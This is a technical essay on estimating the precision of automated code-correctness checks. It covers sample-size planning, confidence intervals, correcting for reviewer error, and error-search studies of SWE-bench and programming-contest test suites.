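An auditor can turn the standard error around to plan a sample. If m is the desired margin of error on each side, then

n = z² θ(1 − θ) / m²

The precision is unknown at this stage, so the auditor has to guess it from a pilot or a similar benchmark. At an expected precision of 90%, a margin of 5 points takes about 138 reviews and a margin of 3 points about 384, and halving any margin quadruples the number of reviews.

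When the list is short, the finite-population correction reduces the number to

nN / (n + N − 1)

For CONCUR's 829 programs, 384 reviews become 263.

| Margin at 90% expected precision | Very long list | 829 programs |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 138 | 119 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 263 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 423 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 669 |

CONCUR's 115 reviews are thus about right for a margin of 5 points. Once the list of accepted programs is long enough, lengthening it hardly changes the number of reviews needed. With a hundred times as many accepted programs, a 3-point margin would take 382 reviews.

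The planning formula is based on the Wald interval, so it is also unreliable near 100%. At an expected precision of 98%, it gives a sample size of only 84 for a 3-point margin. If two of the 84 programs are wrong, the estimate is 97.6%, but the lower end of the Wilson interval is 91.7%, almost 6 points below the estimate. An auditor who expects very few errors should therefore try some likely results in the Wilson formula before choosing a sample size.

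### When reviewers have little time

Reviewing 263 programs is a lot of work. With two reviewers per program, as in CONCUR's audit, it takes 526 reviews instead of 230. The auditor may also need a fresh sample after any change to the oracle.

The objection is fair for large samples, but it isn't a reason to leave out the interval, which takes one line of code to compute at any sample size. The interval matters most when time is short, because readers are then most likely to read too much into the percentage. The number of reviews needed also depends on the audit's purpose. Showing that precision is above 90% may take only 29 reviews if the oracle is very good, while distinguishing 92% from 94% takes thousands.

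People in other fields have accepted large manual reviews. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard for studies that look for medical errors in patient records, calls for researchers to explain how they chose their sample size. One of its examples is a plan to review 2,000 hospital admissions, for a margin of error of 1 percentage point around an expected rate of 5%. But programs can take much longer to judge than records, so a sample that large may not be reasonable for code.

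A language model could do some of the judging. In prediction-powered inference, a model judges every program on the list and people judge a random sample. The auditor takes the model's overall acceptance rate and adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts in the sample. This corrects the model's bias, and if the model and the people usually agree, the differences vary less than the human verdicts alone.

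Arawjo gives a formula for the gain. If ρ is the correlation between human and model verdicts, each human review is worth roughly

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

reviews without the model's help. With a ρ² of 0.4, CONCUR's 115 reviews would be worth about 175. Arawjo considers a judge worth using from about that level and too poor to use below 0.2. The software package that accompanies the paper refuses to report such results with fewer than 15 human labels.

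That is a demanding standard for programs that have already passed an oracle. A judge that accepted every program in CONCUR's sample would agree with the human reviewers 92% of the time but contribute nothing, because it wouldn't separate correct programs from wrong ones. Choi and colleagues found the same problem on multiple-choice exams. They had models judge one another's answers in 56 pairings and corrected for each judge's error rates. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 pairings on the text exam and none on the exam with images would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit.

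### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor with little time may also stop as soon as the running percentage looks good. Suppose an oracle's true precision is 90%, and the auditor plans a long audit but will stop after 20 programs if at most one is wrong. That happens 39% of the time, and the auditor then reports 95% or 100%. This rule biases the estimate upward, because only audits that start well end early, before more programs can offset a lucky start.

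The ordinary intervals don't allow for this, because they assume that the auditor chose the number of reviews without regard to the results. The effect is easy to calculate from the zero-error limits. To support a claim of more than 95% precision, an auditor can plan 59 reviews and allow no errors, or plan 93 and allow at most one. If the true precision is exactly 95%, an auditor following either plan will accept this false claim at most 5% of the time.

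Suppose the auditor reviews 59 programs and, if they find one error, extends the audit to 93, hoping to find no more. The first stage wrongly supports the claim 4.8% of the time. The extension adds a 2.6% risk, which is the chance of finding exactly one error in the first 59 programs and none in the next 34. The total risk is 7.5% instead of 5%, and a further extension to 124 reviews with two errors allowed would raise it again.

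The simplest remedy is to write down the number of reviews before starting. An auditor can also set a stopping rule that depends on the results, as long as the interval accounts for it. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) analyses one such rule, in which sampling stops at a set number of finds or a set number of reviews, whichever comes first. If the finds are wrong programs, this rule saves time on a bad oracle because the errors soon reach the limit.

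Auditors who want to be free to stop at any point need an interval that holds at every sample size at once. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a paper on monitoring a model for changes in performance, gives such a bound. The bound divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, so it is wider at each one. For 115 reviews out of 829, it allows the true share of wrong programs to exceed the observed share by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the same type of bound with the sample size fixed in advance. Both bounds are loose because they ignore how rare the errors are. Still, the freedom to stop early doubles the margin, so an auditor who can do only a hundred or so reviews will usually do better to fix the number in advance.

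## The view that human reviewers must be tested too

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but is calculated as if every reviewer's verdict were correct. If reviewers miss a third of the wrong programs, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the error this causes. On this view, a reviewer's label is itself a measurement, and auditors should find out its error rates, as doctors do for a blood test.

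Human reviewers sometimes contradict each other, which is good reason to doubt their labels. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers whether machine-written patches (changes to existing code) were equivalent to the human programmers' own bug fixes. Five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on 118. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers, the developers agreed on 155 patches and contradicted each other on the other 34.

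### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Let p be the true precision (θ in the interval formulas above), s the chance that a reviewer confirms a correct program, and t the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one. The share of reviewed programs that the audit reports as correct is then, on average,

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

The first term is the correct programs that reviewers confirm, and the second is the wrong programs that they let through.

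Suppose p = 0.90, s = 0.98 and t = 0.70. Of 1,000 reviewed programs, 900 are correct, and the reviewers mark 882 of them as correct. They also mark 30 of the 100 wrong programs as correct. The total is 912, so the audit's estimate of precision is 91.2%.

That estimate is only 1.2 points too high, even though the reviewers missed 30 wrong programs and rejected 18 correct ones. The two kinds of error shift the estimate in opposite directions and largely cancel, so a plausible percentage is no evidence that the reviewers are accurate. The list of errors is less reliable than the percentage. Of its 88 programs, 18 are correct, and anyone who uses it to repair the oracle will not see the 30 wrong programs it omits.

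Reviewer error also shrinks differences between oracles. The formula can be rearranged as

q = (1 − t) + p(s + t − 1)

so each point of precision moves the reported share by s + t − 1 points, here 0.68. If a second oracle has a precision of 80%, the same reviewers will report 84.4%, and a true difference of 10 points will look like 6.8.

Wrongful rejections are easier to control than missed faults. A reviewer can often prove that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails, but no single input can prove that a program is correct. An audit that requires a failing input for every rejection should therefore have s close to 100%, and its remaining errors will mostly be missed faults, which make the reported precision too high.

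### How much reviewers miss

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short HumanEval functions, each with an LLM-written assertion about the function's result. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

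The gap was widest on the task of listing the elements two lists have in common, which ChatGPT got wrong in Liu and colleagues' example. About 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion accepted it, while only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error. The incorrect assertion rejects a correct result whenever a common element appears twice in the first list.

These programmers spent about two minutes on each item. Auditors with a reference solution and more time should do better, but Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience improved accuracy, so hiring senior people may not be enough.

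Reviewers can miss bugs even when they spend about an hour on each program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a model's answer. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, but they still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

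### Correcting for reviewer error

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example this is 0.612/0.68 = 90%, which is the true value. Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive.

Nobody measured s and t for CONCUR's audit, so the table corrects its reported 92.2% for a range of values to show how much they matter. The values apply to the final labels, after both reviewers have discussed their disagreements.

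| Wrong programs caught (t) | s = 100% | s = 98% | s = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| 70% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 87.9% | 93.7% |

The corrected figures range from 84.3% to 97.0%, wider than the Wilson interval of 85.8% to 95.8%. If all nine rejections were right and the reviewers caught 70% of the wrong programs, the 829 accepted programs would include about 93 wrong ones instead of 65.

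The correction divides by s + t − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers who confirm wrong programs as readily as correct ones. When J is 0, the reported share is the same whatever the precision, so it can't be used to estimate the precision. When J is close to 0, a small error in q becomes a large error in the estimate, because the correction multiplies it by 1/J.

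The formula can also give impossible answers. Reviewers with the error rates that Kaufman and Murali measured have a J of 0.229 and would, on average, report between 51.0% and 73.9% of programs as correct, whatever the precision. Putting CONCUR's 92.2% into the formula with those rates gives a precision of 180%. The rates probably don't apply to CONCUR's reviewers, who had a different task.

Even a possible answer may be very uncertain, since auditors have to estimate s and t from programs whose correctness they already know. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance. With n reviewed programs, m known correct ones and r known wrong ones, it is

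[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²t(1 − t)/r] / J²

In the earlier example, with 115 programs reviewed and 50 of each known kind, the standard error is 2.6 points for the raw share and 4.8 for the corrected estimate. The correction removes a bias of 1.2 points but makes the estimate much noisier, so here the raw share will usually be closer to the truth. Edwards and colleagues' example, an HIV survey, has the same problem. Their correction lowers the estimated infection rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, partly because the validation data include only 32 uninfected people.

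For most audits, the correction is more useful for trying out assumptions, as in the table, than for producing a new main estimate. If J is low, improving the reviewing will help more than applying the correction.

Applying one pair of error rates to several models' programs adds another risk. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the correction with language models as the reviewers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using the same rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with an interval that made the wrong ranking look conclusive. The same could happen with human reviewers if one model's mistakes are harder to spot.

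Auditors who can get better labels for a random part of their own sample, for instance by having specialists spend a day on each of 30 programs, can instead use prediction-powered inference, with the ordinary reviewers' labels in place of the language model's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also doesn't require the assumption that reviewers do as well on the audit's programs as on some other set.

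### METR's maintainers and the 47 human patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an audit that included a test of its reviewers. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all open-source projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for issues in those projects. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check.

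METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but not where each one came from. Because the projects' usual automatic checks could not run on the old versions of the code, it also told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It asked them to ignore missing tests but otherwise review as they normally would, and either accept each patch or request changes.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. If the standard is whether a maintainer would merge the patch, these are known to meet it. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

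METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Before the division, the models' average pass rate on the automated tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their average acceptance rate. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points. These two gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, so the maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed, or 57% after dividing by 0.68.

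This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with t = 1, since

(q + 1 − 1) / (s + 1 − 1) = q/s

METR thus assumed that the maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. It could not measure how often they do so among patches that pass the tests, because it included no passing patches that it knew to be unfit. In the separate check of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues, but those patches may have been easier to reject.

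If t is lower, the corrected share drops from 57% to 50% when the maintainers catch 90% of unfit patches, and to about 40% when they catch 80%. At 80%, the two kinds of reviewer error almost cancel, so the raw gap of 35 points is about right. METR's assumption therefore favors the AI models.

The 68% is also uncertain, and it could be too high or too low. It comes from only 47 patches, and its Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error bars, though it alone would allow a normalised gap of about 15 to 29 points.

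Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers accept a good AI patch as often as a good human one. They may have recognised some of the old human patches, and METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed which patches were AI-written. Either could have affected their decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 146 respondents were less willing to accept a reorganisation of code without further explanation when it was AI-written than when it was human-written, and 21 were more willing, although both had passed the automatic checks. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its existence is hard to explain by reviewer error alone, because for the gap to vanish, METR's maintainers would have had to refuse about six in ten of the AI patches that deserved merging.

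### A wrong verdict or a different standard

The maintainers may have been right about the human patches they refused. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to something they would merge. A project's standards can change over the years, and maintainers differ over style. If a refusal correctly applies today's standard, it isn't a reviewer error, and dividing by 68% corrects too much.

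The same distinction matters for the AI patches. METR asked the maintainers for the main reason for each refusal and offered three categories:

- core functionality, where the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs
- damage to other code
- code quality, such as verbose code or a breach of the project's conventions.

A patch refused only for code quality may still meet every requirement in the issue. It is a false accept if the standard is "a maintainer would merge it", but not if it is "it meets the written task". The reasons for failure also differed between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more patches failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests. An audit that recorded only "accept" or "refuse" would have missed most of that progress.

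METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is much smaller but separates the standards more clearly. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that the human programmers had written. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions and judged none fit to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers found the following problems with those four.

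| Problem | Patches affected, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 1 |
| Too few tests | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other code-quality problems | 2 |

The tests' precision was 3 out of 4 when reviewers judged core functionality and 0 out of 4 when they judged readiness to merge. Four patches are far too few to estimate either figure (the Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 out of 4 runs from 19% to 99%), but sampling error can't explain the difference, because the reviewers judged the same four patches by both standards.

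In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that labels like "correct" and "resolved" often hide such differences. Each of the usual standards has its own weakness.

| Standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a stronger test suite | HumanEval's extended tests | The tests may be wrong, or demand more than the task does |
| Behaves like a reference solution | Le and colleagues' developers | Rejects valid alternatives |
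| Meets the written task | CONCUR's checklist | The task may be vague |
| A maintainer would merge it | METR's maintainers | Mixes correctness with style and local custom |

On SWE-bench, a program can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. OpenAI notes that issue descriptions, merged code and tests don't always match, because people wrote them to collaborate, not to set self-contained exercises. The choice of standard should depend on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If the claim is that models solve the stated tasks, reviewers should judge programs against the written task and record style complaints separately. A claim that models produce usable work needs a standard closer to METR's. METR adds that its models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work.

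### Mixing in programs of known correctness

METR tested the maintainers only on good work, using human-written patches. To estimate t as well, an audit needs to include wrong programs among its known-answer controls.

1. Choose programs that the oracle accepted and that specialists have checked at length against the written standard. Use some of them as correct controls.
2. Put one fault into each of the others and run the oracle again. Keep only those that it still accepts, because the reviewers' real task is to find faults that the oracle missed.
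3. For each broken program, record the requirement it violates and, where possible, an input or execution that shows the failure.
4. Mix the controls into the audit sample in random order and in the same format, without telling the reviewers how many there are.
5. Ask for a reason with every rejection. A reviewer who rejects a broken program for an imaginary fault hasn't caught the real one.
6. Leave the controls out when calculating the reported precision.

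An auditor could model a test case for reviewers on CONCUR's own errors by taking a correct program in which two threads share an object and moving the creation of that object into each thread. The threads would no longer interact, but Java Pathfinder would probably still accept the program, for the same reasons that it accepted the example with two `ServerStatusBeforeSplit` objects.

McAleese and colleagues used a stricter procedure to make their bugs subtle. The contractors who inserted the bugs were asked to check that a language model reviewing the altered code missed each one in at least one of three tries. The contractors also described each bug as if they had found it in review, which gave the researchers an answer key.

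Controls take as long to review as real programs, so adding 100 would almost double the work of CONCUR's audit. If reviewers catch all of 20 broken controls, the zero-error formula supports a t above 86%, and if they catch all of 29, it supports a t above 90%. However, auditors who plan to use the Rogan–Gladen correction need more correct controls than broken ones. When precision is high, most reviewed programs are correct, so a small error in s distorts the corrected estimate more than a larger error in t. With the error rates from the example, the best split of 100 controls is about 73 correct and 27 broken.

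Auditors can also collect real mistakes instead of planting faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but many failed a stronger set. After data collection, the researchers checked every label against written rules and changed 11, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, at the highest of three effort settings, caught 30 of the 55 wrong patches and confirmed 33 of the 35 correct ones.

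The same reviews give a J of 0.49 under the corrected labels and 0.28 under the original ones. Even the corrected labels may be too strict, since a language model later judged that 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong had failed a test of behaviour that the issue doesn't call for. Some of the reviewer's apparent misses could therefore be correct acceptances.

A reviewer's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports the accuracy of 51 people who labelled medical images. Without AI help, their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 60.4% against the dataset's original labels and 76.4% against an independent reference standard for the same images. If the benchmark's authors write the controls, they may build their own misreading of a task into the answer key, and reviewers who share the misreading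 will get full marks.

Planted faults also may not resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than bugs that reviewers had already found in real model answers. But that comparison leaves out the real bugs that everyone missed, so nobody knows how the inserted bugs compare with those. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that models' bugs generally differ from human ones. Practitioners in its survey named two exceptions, misread instructions and missed corner cases, so those may be the safest faults to plant by hand.

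A value of t from controls therefore applies to faults like the planted ones. Extending it to other faults requires an assumption, which auditors should state. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, states such an assumption. The study applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a model's judgments of whether two review comments made the same point. It measured the model's error rates only on pairs that included an AI-written comment, and it calls it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the rates also hold for pairs written by humans.

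## The view that searching for errors teaches more than random sampling

In a random sample of programs that a good oracle has accepted, nearly all are correct. CONCUR's reviewers found nine wrong programs in 230 reviews, about one for every 26 reviews. If 2% of the accepted programs had been wrong instead of 8%, the reviewers would have needed about 100 reviews for each error. Some researchers would rather spend that time on programs they already have reason to suspect, or on new tests that make wrong programs fail.

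Better models make random review even less productive. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied automatic checks that each cover one requirement of a task. In an experiment on heart-tracing data, the share of usable sets of outputs from a Llama model with no failure of the requirement rose from 13% before further training to 100% after it. An auditor who looked only at fresh outputs could then no longer measure how well the check caught such failures. They didn't study program graders, but the same problem can arise in any audit of errors that are becoming rare.

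A search also produces reusable test inputs. When an input exposes a fault, auditors can add it to the test suite to catch the same fault in later programs, whereas a reviewer's verdict applies to only one program.

### Patches that behave differently from the reference

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* describes a search for errors in all 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first ran each project's full test suite, not only the test files the benchmark uses. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a functional test that the human developers' own fix, the reference patch, had passed.

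They then looked for subtler faults with a tool they had built, called PatchDiff.

1. PatchDiff finds functions that the project's own tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

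PatchDiff found a difference in 260 patches (29.6%), of which 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When automatic simplification was off, SymPy refused to create a point with ordinary real coordinates, because a check for imaginary numbers misfired. The two patches treat the check differently, as this simplified version shows:

```python
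# Reference patch: repair the check
for c in coords:
    if im(c).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError

# Accepted patch: skip the check when simplification is off
for c in coords:
    if evaluate and im(c):
        raise ValueError
```

The accepted patch removes the false alarm, but it also lets through coordinates that really are imaginary. To see this from the code alone, a reviewer has to find out how `im()` behaves when `evaluate` is false. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which raises the error under the reference patch but not under the accepted one.

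A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, so the researchers drew 77 of the 260 suspicious patches and judged them by hand. One author examined each patch and consulted a second in doubtful cases.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 11 broke something that had worked before, 6 fixed only part of the issue, and 5 made harmful extra changes or plain coding errors |
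| Correct | 4 | The reference patch made an unrelated change, or the test used an input with no defined result |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue doesn't settle which behaviour is right |

In a typical uncertain case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. The reference patch and the accepted patch both stop the crash, but only the reference patch ensures that a reloaded figure still has access to its drawing surface. The issue doesn't specify what should happen after reloading.

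If 22 of every 77 suspicious patches are incorrect, then about 74 of all 260 are. The researchers added 23 patches that only the developers' tests had shown to be incorrect, for a total of about 97, or 11% of the 877. At that rate, 77 patches drawn at random from the whole list would have contained only eight or nine errors, less than half the 22 found by reading 77 suspicious ones.

The 11% estimate could be too low because it counts all the uncertain patches as correct. If they were all wrong, it would be about 31%. The estimate also counts as correct the 594 patches that neither step singled out, which nobody read.

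### SWE-ABS and tests aimed at plausible mistakes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added new tests to SWE-bench Verified. Both stages of their method use a language model, which was GPT-5 in the main experiment.

In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests to increase coverage. It then loosens any that seem to depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate analysis traces which lines of code affect the patched lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

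But a test can run a faulty line and still pass. In the second stage, the model therefore writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests but are meant to be subtly wrong. A majority vote of three model judgments decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. The next step depends on the mutant's test result.

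| | Mutant passes the tests | Mutant fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like the reference | Nothing to fix | The model loosens the test |
| Behaves differently | The model writes a test to reject it | Nothing to fix |

Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank.

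The exercise cost about $1,250 in model use, or 57 cents per rejected patch. Manual review would cost more. Most of the gain came from asking for more tests, which exposed patches on 190 tasks. The coverage step raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues give the example of a change to Django, a Python web framework. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 accepted patches do not. Those patches passed because the original tests used only string passwords, and they fail a new test that uses a number.

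Whether those 25 patches are false accepts depends on the standard. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A reviewer in the 2025 study might have labelled such a patch "uncertain", but SWE-ABS has no such category and counts any patch that fails a new test as wrong. This makes the 19.78% hard to compare with the earlier 11%, as does the fact that the patches came from different agents.

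### The new tests can be wrong too

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to details of the reference patch. In one task, a bug crashed the testing tool pytest when it displayed certain data. The reference patch happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to use the same limit. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests before computing their main results.

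They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Even after the repairs, the 53 tasks account for 23% of the rejections, since excluding them lowers the total from 2,184 to 1,683.

Two members of Yu's team also classified 100 rejected patches by type of error, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches, so the exercise doesn't measure how many rejections were justified.

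*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), another account of the study of AI reviewers by Shen, Zhang and Wang, comes closer to the audit that SWE-ABS needs. The study used 90 patches for Django. SWE-ABS had rejected 60 of them, and the other 30 had passed its strengthened tests. The researchers checked the labels and found that eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. Seven had failed on a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one had failed a broken test.

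On those labels, 52 of the 60 rejections (87%) were right, with a Wilson interval of 76% to 93% if the sample is treated as simple random. The true share could be much lower, because a language model later flagged 32 of the remaining "wrong" labels as doubtful. If all 32 flags were correct, only about a third of the 60 rejections are clear false accepts.

The same problem appears in older research. Wu and colleagues describe a set of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Generated tests flagged 16 of them, and closer inspection showed that ten were wrongly labelled and six were false alarms. The result was useful, but counting failed tests could not have separated the wrong labels from the false alarms.

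### Coding agents as auditors of contest tests

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, put much more work into checking what their search found. They examined 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, had accepted on 106 problems. For each problem, five coding agents separately wrote up to 50 test inputs. The agents saw the problem statement and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs being audited.

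A program that gave an unexpected answer was only a suspect at this stage. Xie and colleagues then ran three checks:

- Was the expected answer right? They took the majority answer of eight accepted solutions, compared it with the answers of a larger group, and settled disputes with slow but simple programs that try every possibility.
- Was the input legal? A validation program, which a language model had written from the problem statement alone, had to accept it.
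- Was the difference more than rounding? They dropped cases in which two decimal answers differed only by a harmless amount.

The agent based on OpenAI's Codex produced 729 repeatable failures. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of them because the larger group of accepted programs agreed with the suspect program rather than with the eight reference solutions. All but two of those came from a single problem, so faulty reference solutions for one problem can cause many correct programs to be flagged as wrong. Another 15 were rounding differences, which left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the total.

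The five agents together exposed 906 programs, or 4.4%. The legality check removed even more: 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem forbids.

One author then reviewed by hand 202 of the findings, drawn at random within each problem, and overturned none. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the share of false findings is 1.87%, so at least about 889 of the 906 programs are wrong. If so, the official tests' precision on these 20,375 programs is at most 95.6%. The researchers rightly call 906 a lower bound. They are also right not to extend it to the whole site, because they took the first 200 accepted programs for each problem instead of a random sample.

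Contest problems suit this method unusually well because they have precise rules for valid input and many accepted solutions to compare. A software issue often has only one reference patch and a vague description, which is why the 2025 study ended with so many uncertain verdicts.

### OpenAI's audits of the tasks themselves

An auditor can also search for bad tasks instead of bad programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

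| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests demand unrequested behaviour | 18.8% | The original fix covered three issues, and the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. This favours flawed tasks, because models will often fail a task if its tests reject correct patches. The 59.4% flaw rate among the chosen tasks therefore doesn't represent SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500. If 5% of the 362 tasks it didn't select were flawed in the same way, the overall share would be 20%, but nobody reviewed a random sample of them to find out.

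The engineers judged tasks, not accepted programs, so 59.4% isn't a rate of false accepts either. The two main flaws cause tests to reject correct work, which lowers recall. The selection may even have made OpenAI less likely to find false accepts, because weak tests are easy to pass and o3 would have seemed to solve those tasks.

The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 of the tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

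The counts of 200 and 249 are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. If the judgments are right, these percentages are lower bounds for the whole benchmark, because the other 445 tasks never received the deeper review. A forum post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, reports a check of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the figures may well be compatible.

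OpenAI's reviewers looked for one flaw that leads directly to false accepts: tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Neither figure gives the grader's precision, because a model may still solve a poorly tested task correctly. Only someone who reads the accepted patches can say how often that happened.

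### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Let w be the share of accepted programs that a search flags, v the share of flagged programs that are really wrong, and u the share of unflagged programs that are wrong. The share of false accepts is then

f = wv + (1 − w)u

A search establishes w, the share of programs it flags, and a manual audit of the flagged programs gives an estimate of v, the share of them that were graded wrongly. If nobody samples the unflagged programs, their error rate u is unknown. The auditor can then say only that the overall error rate f is at least wv, so precision is at most 1 − wv.

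For SWE-ABS, w is 19.78%, which is a lower bound on false accepts only if v is 100%. If 87% of the rejections are right, as in the Django sample, the lower bound is about 17%. If only a third are right, it is 6.6%. Even 6.6% would mean more than 700 wrong patches, far more than a random audit of a hundred or so patches could have found. The search is therefore very good evidence that the original tests were weak, but poor evidence of exactly how weak they were.

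Some errors will escape any search. In the Django sample, three of the 30 patches that had passed SWE-ABS's tests were wrong, because they fail on inputs that no test uses. *SWE-ABS* also traces dependencies only within a single function or class, and Yu and colleagues concede that it may miss effects elsewhere in a project. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes such an effect in a Django issue that changes how one function formats text, so a second function that reverses the formatting has to change too. The reference patch changes both functions, so a search that compares patches with the reference might catch a patch that changes only the first. If the reference patch had also left out the second change, the comparison would not have revealed the error.

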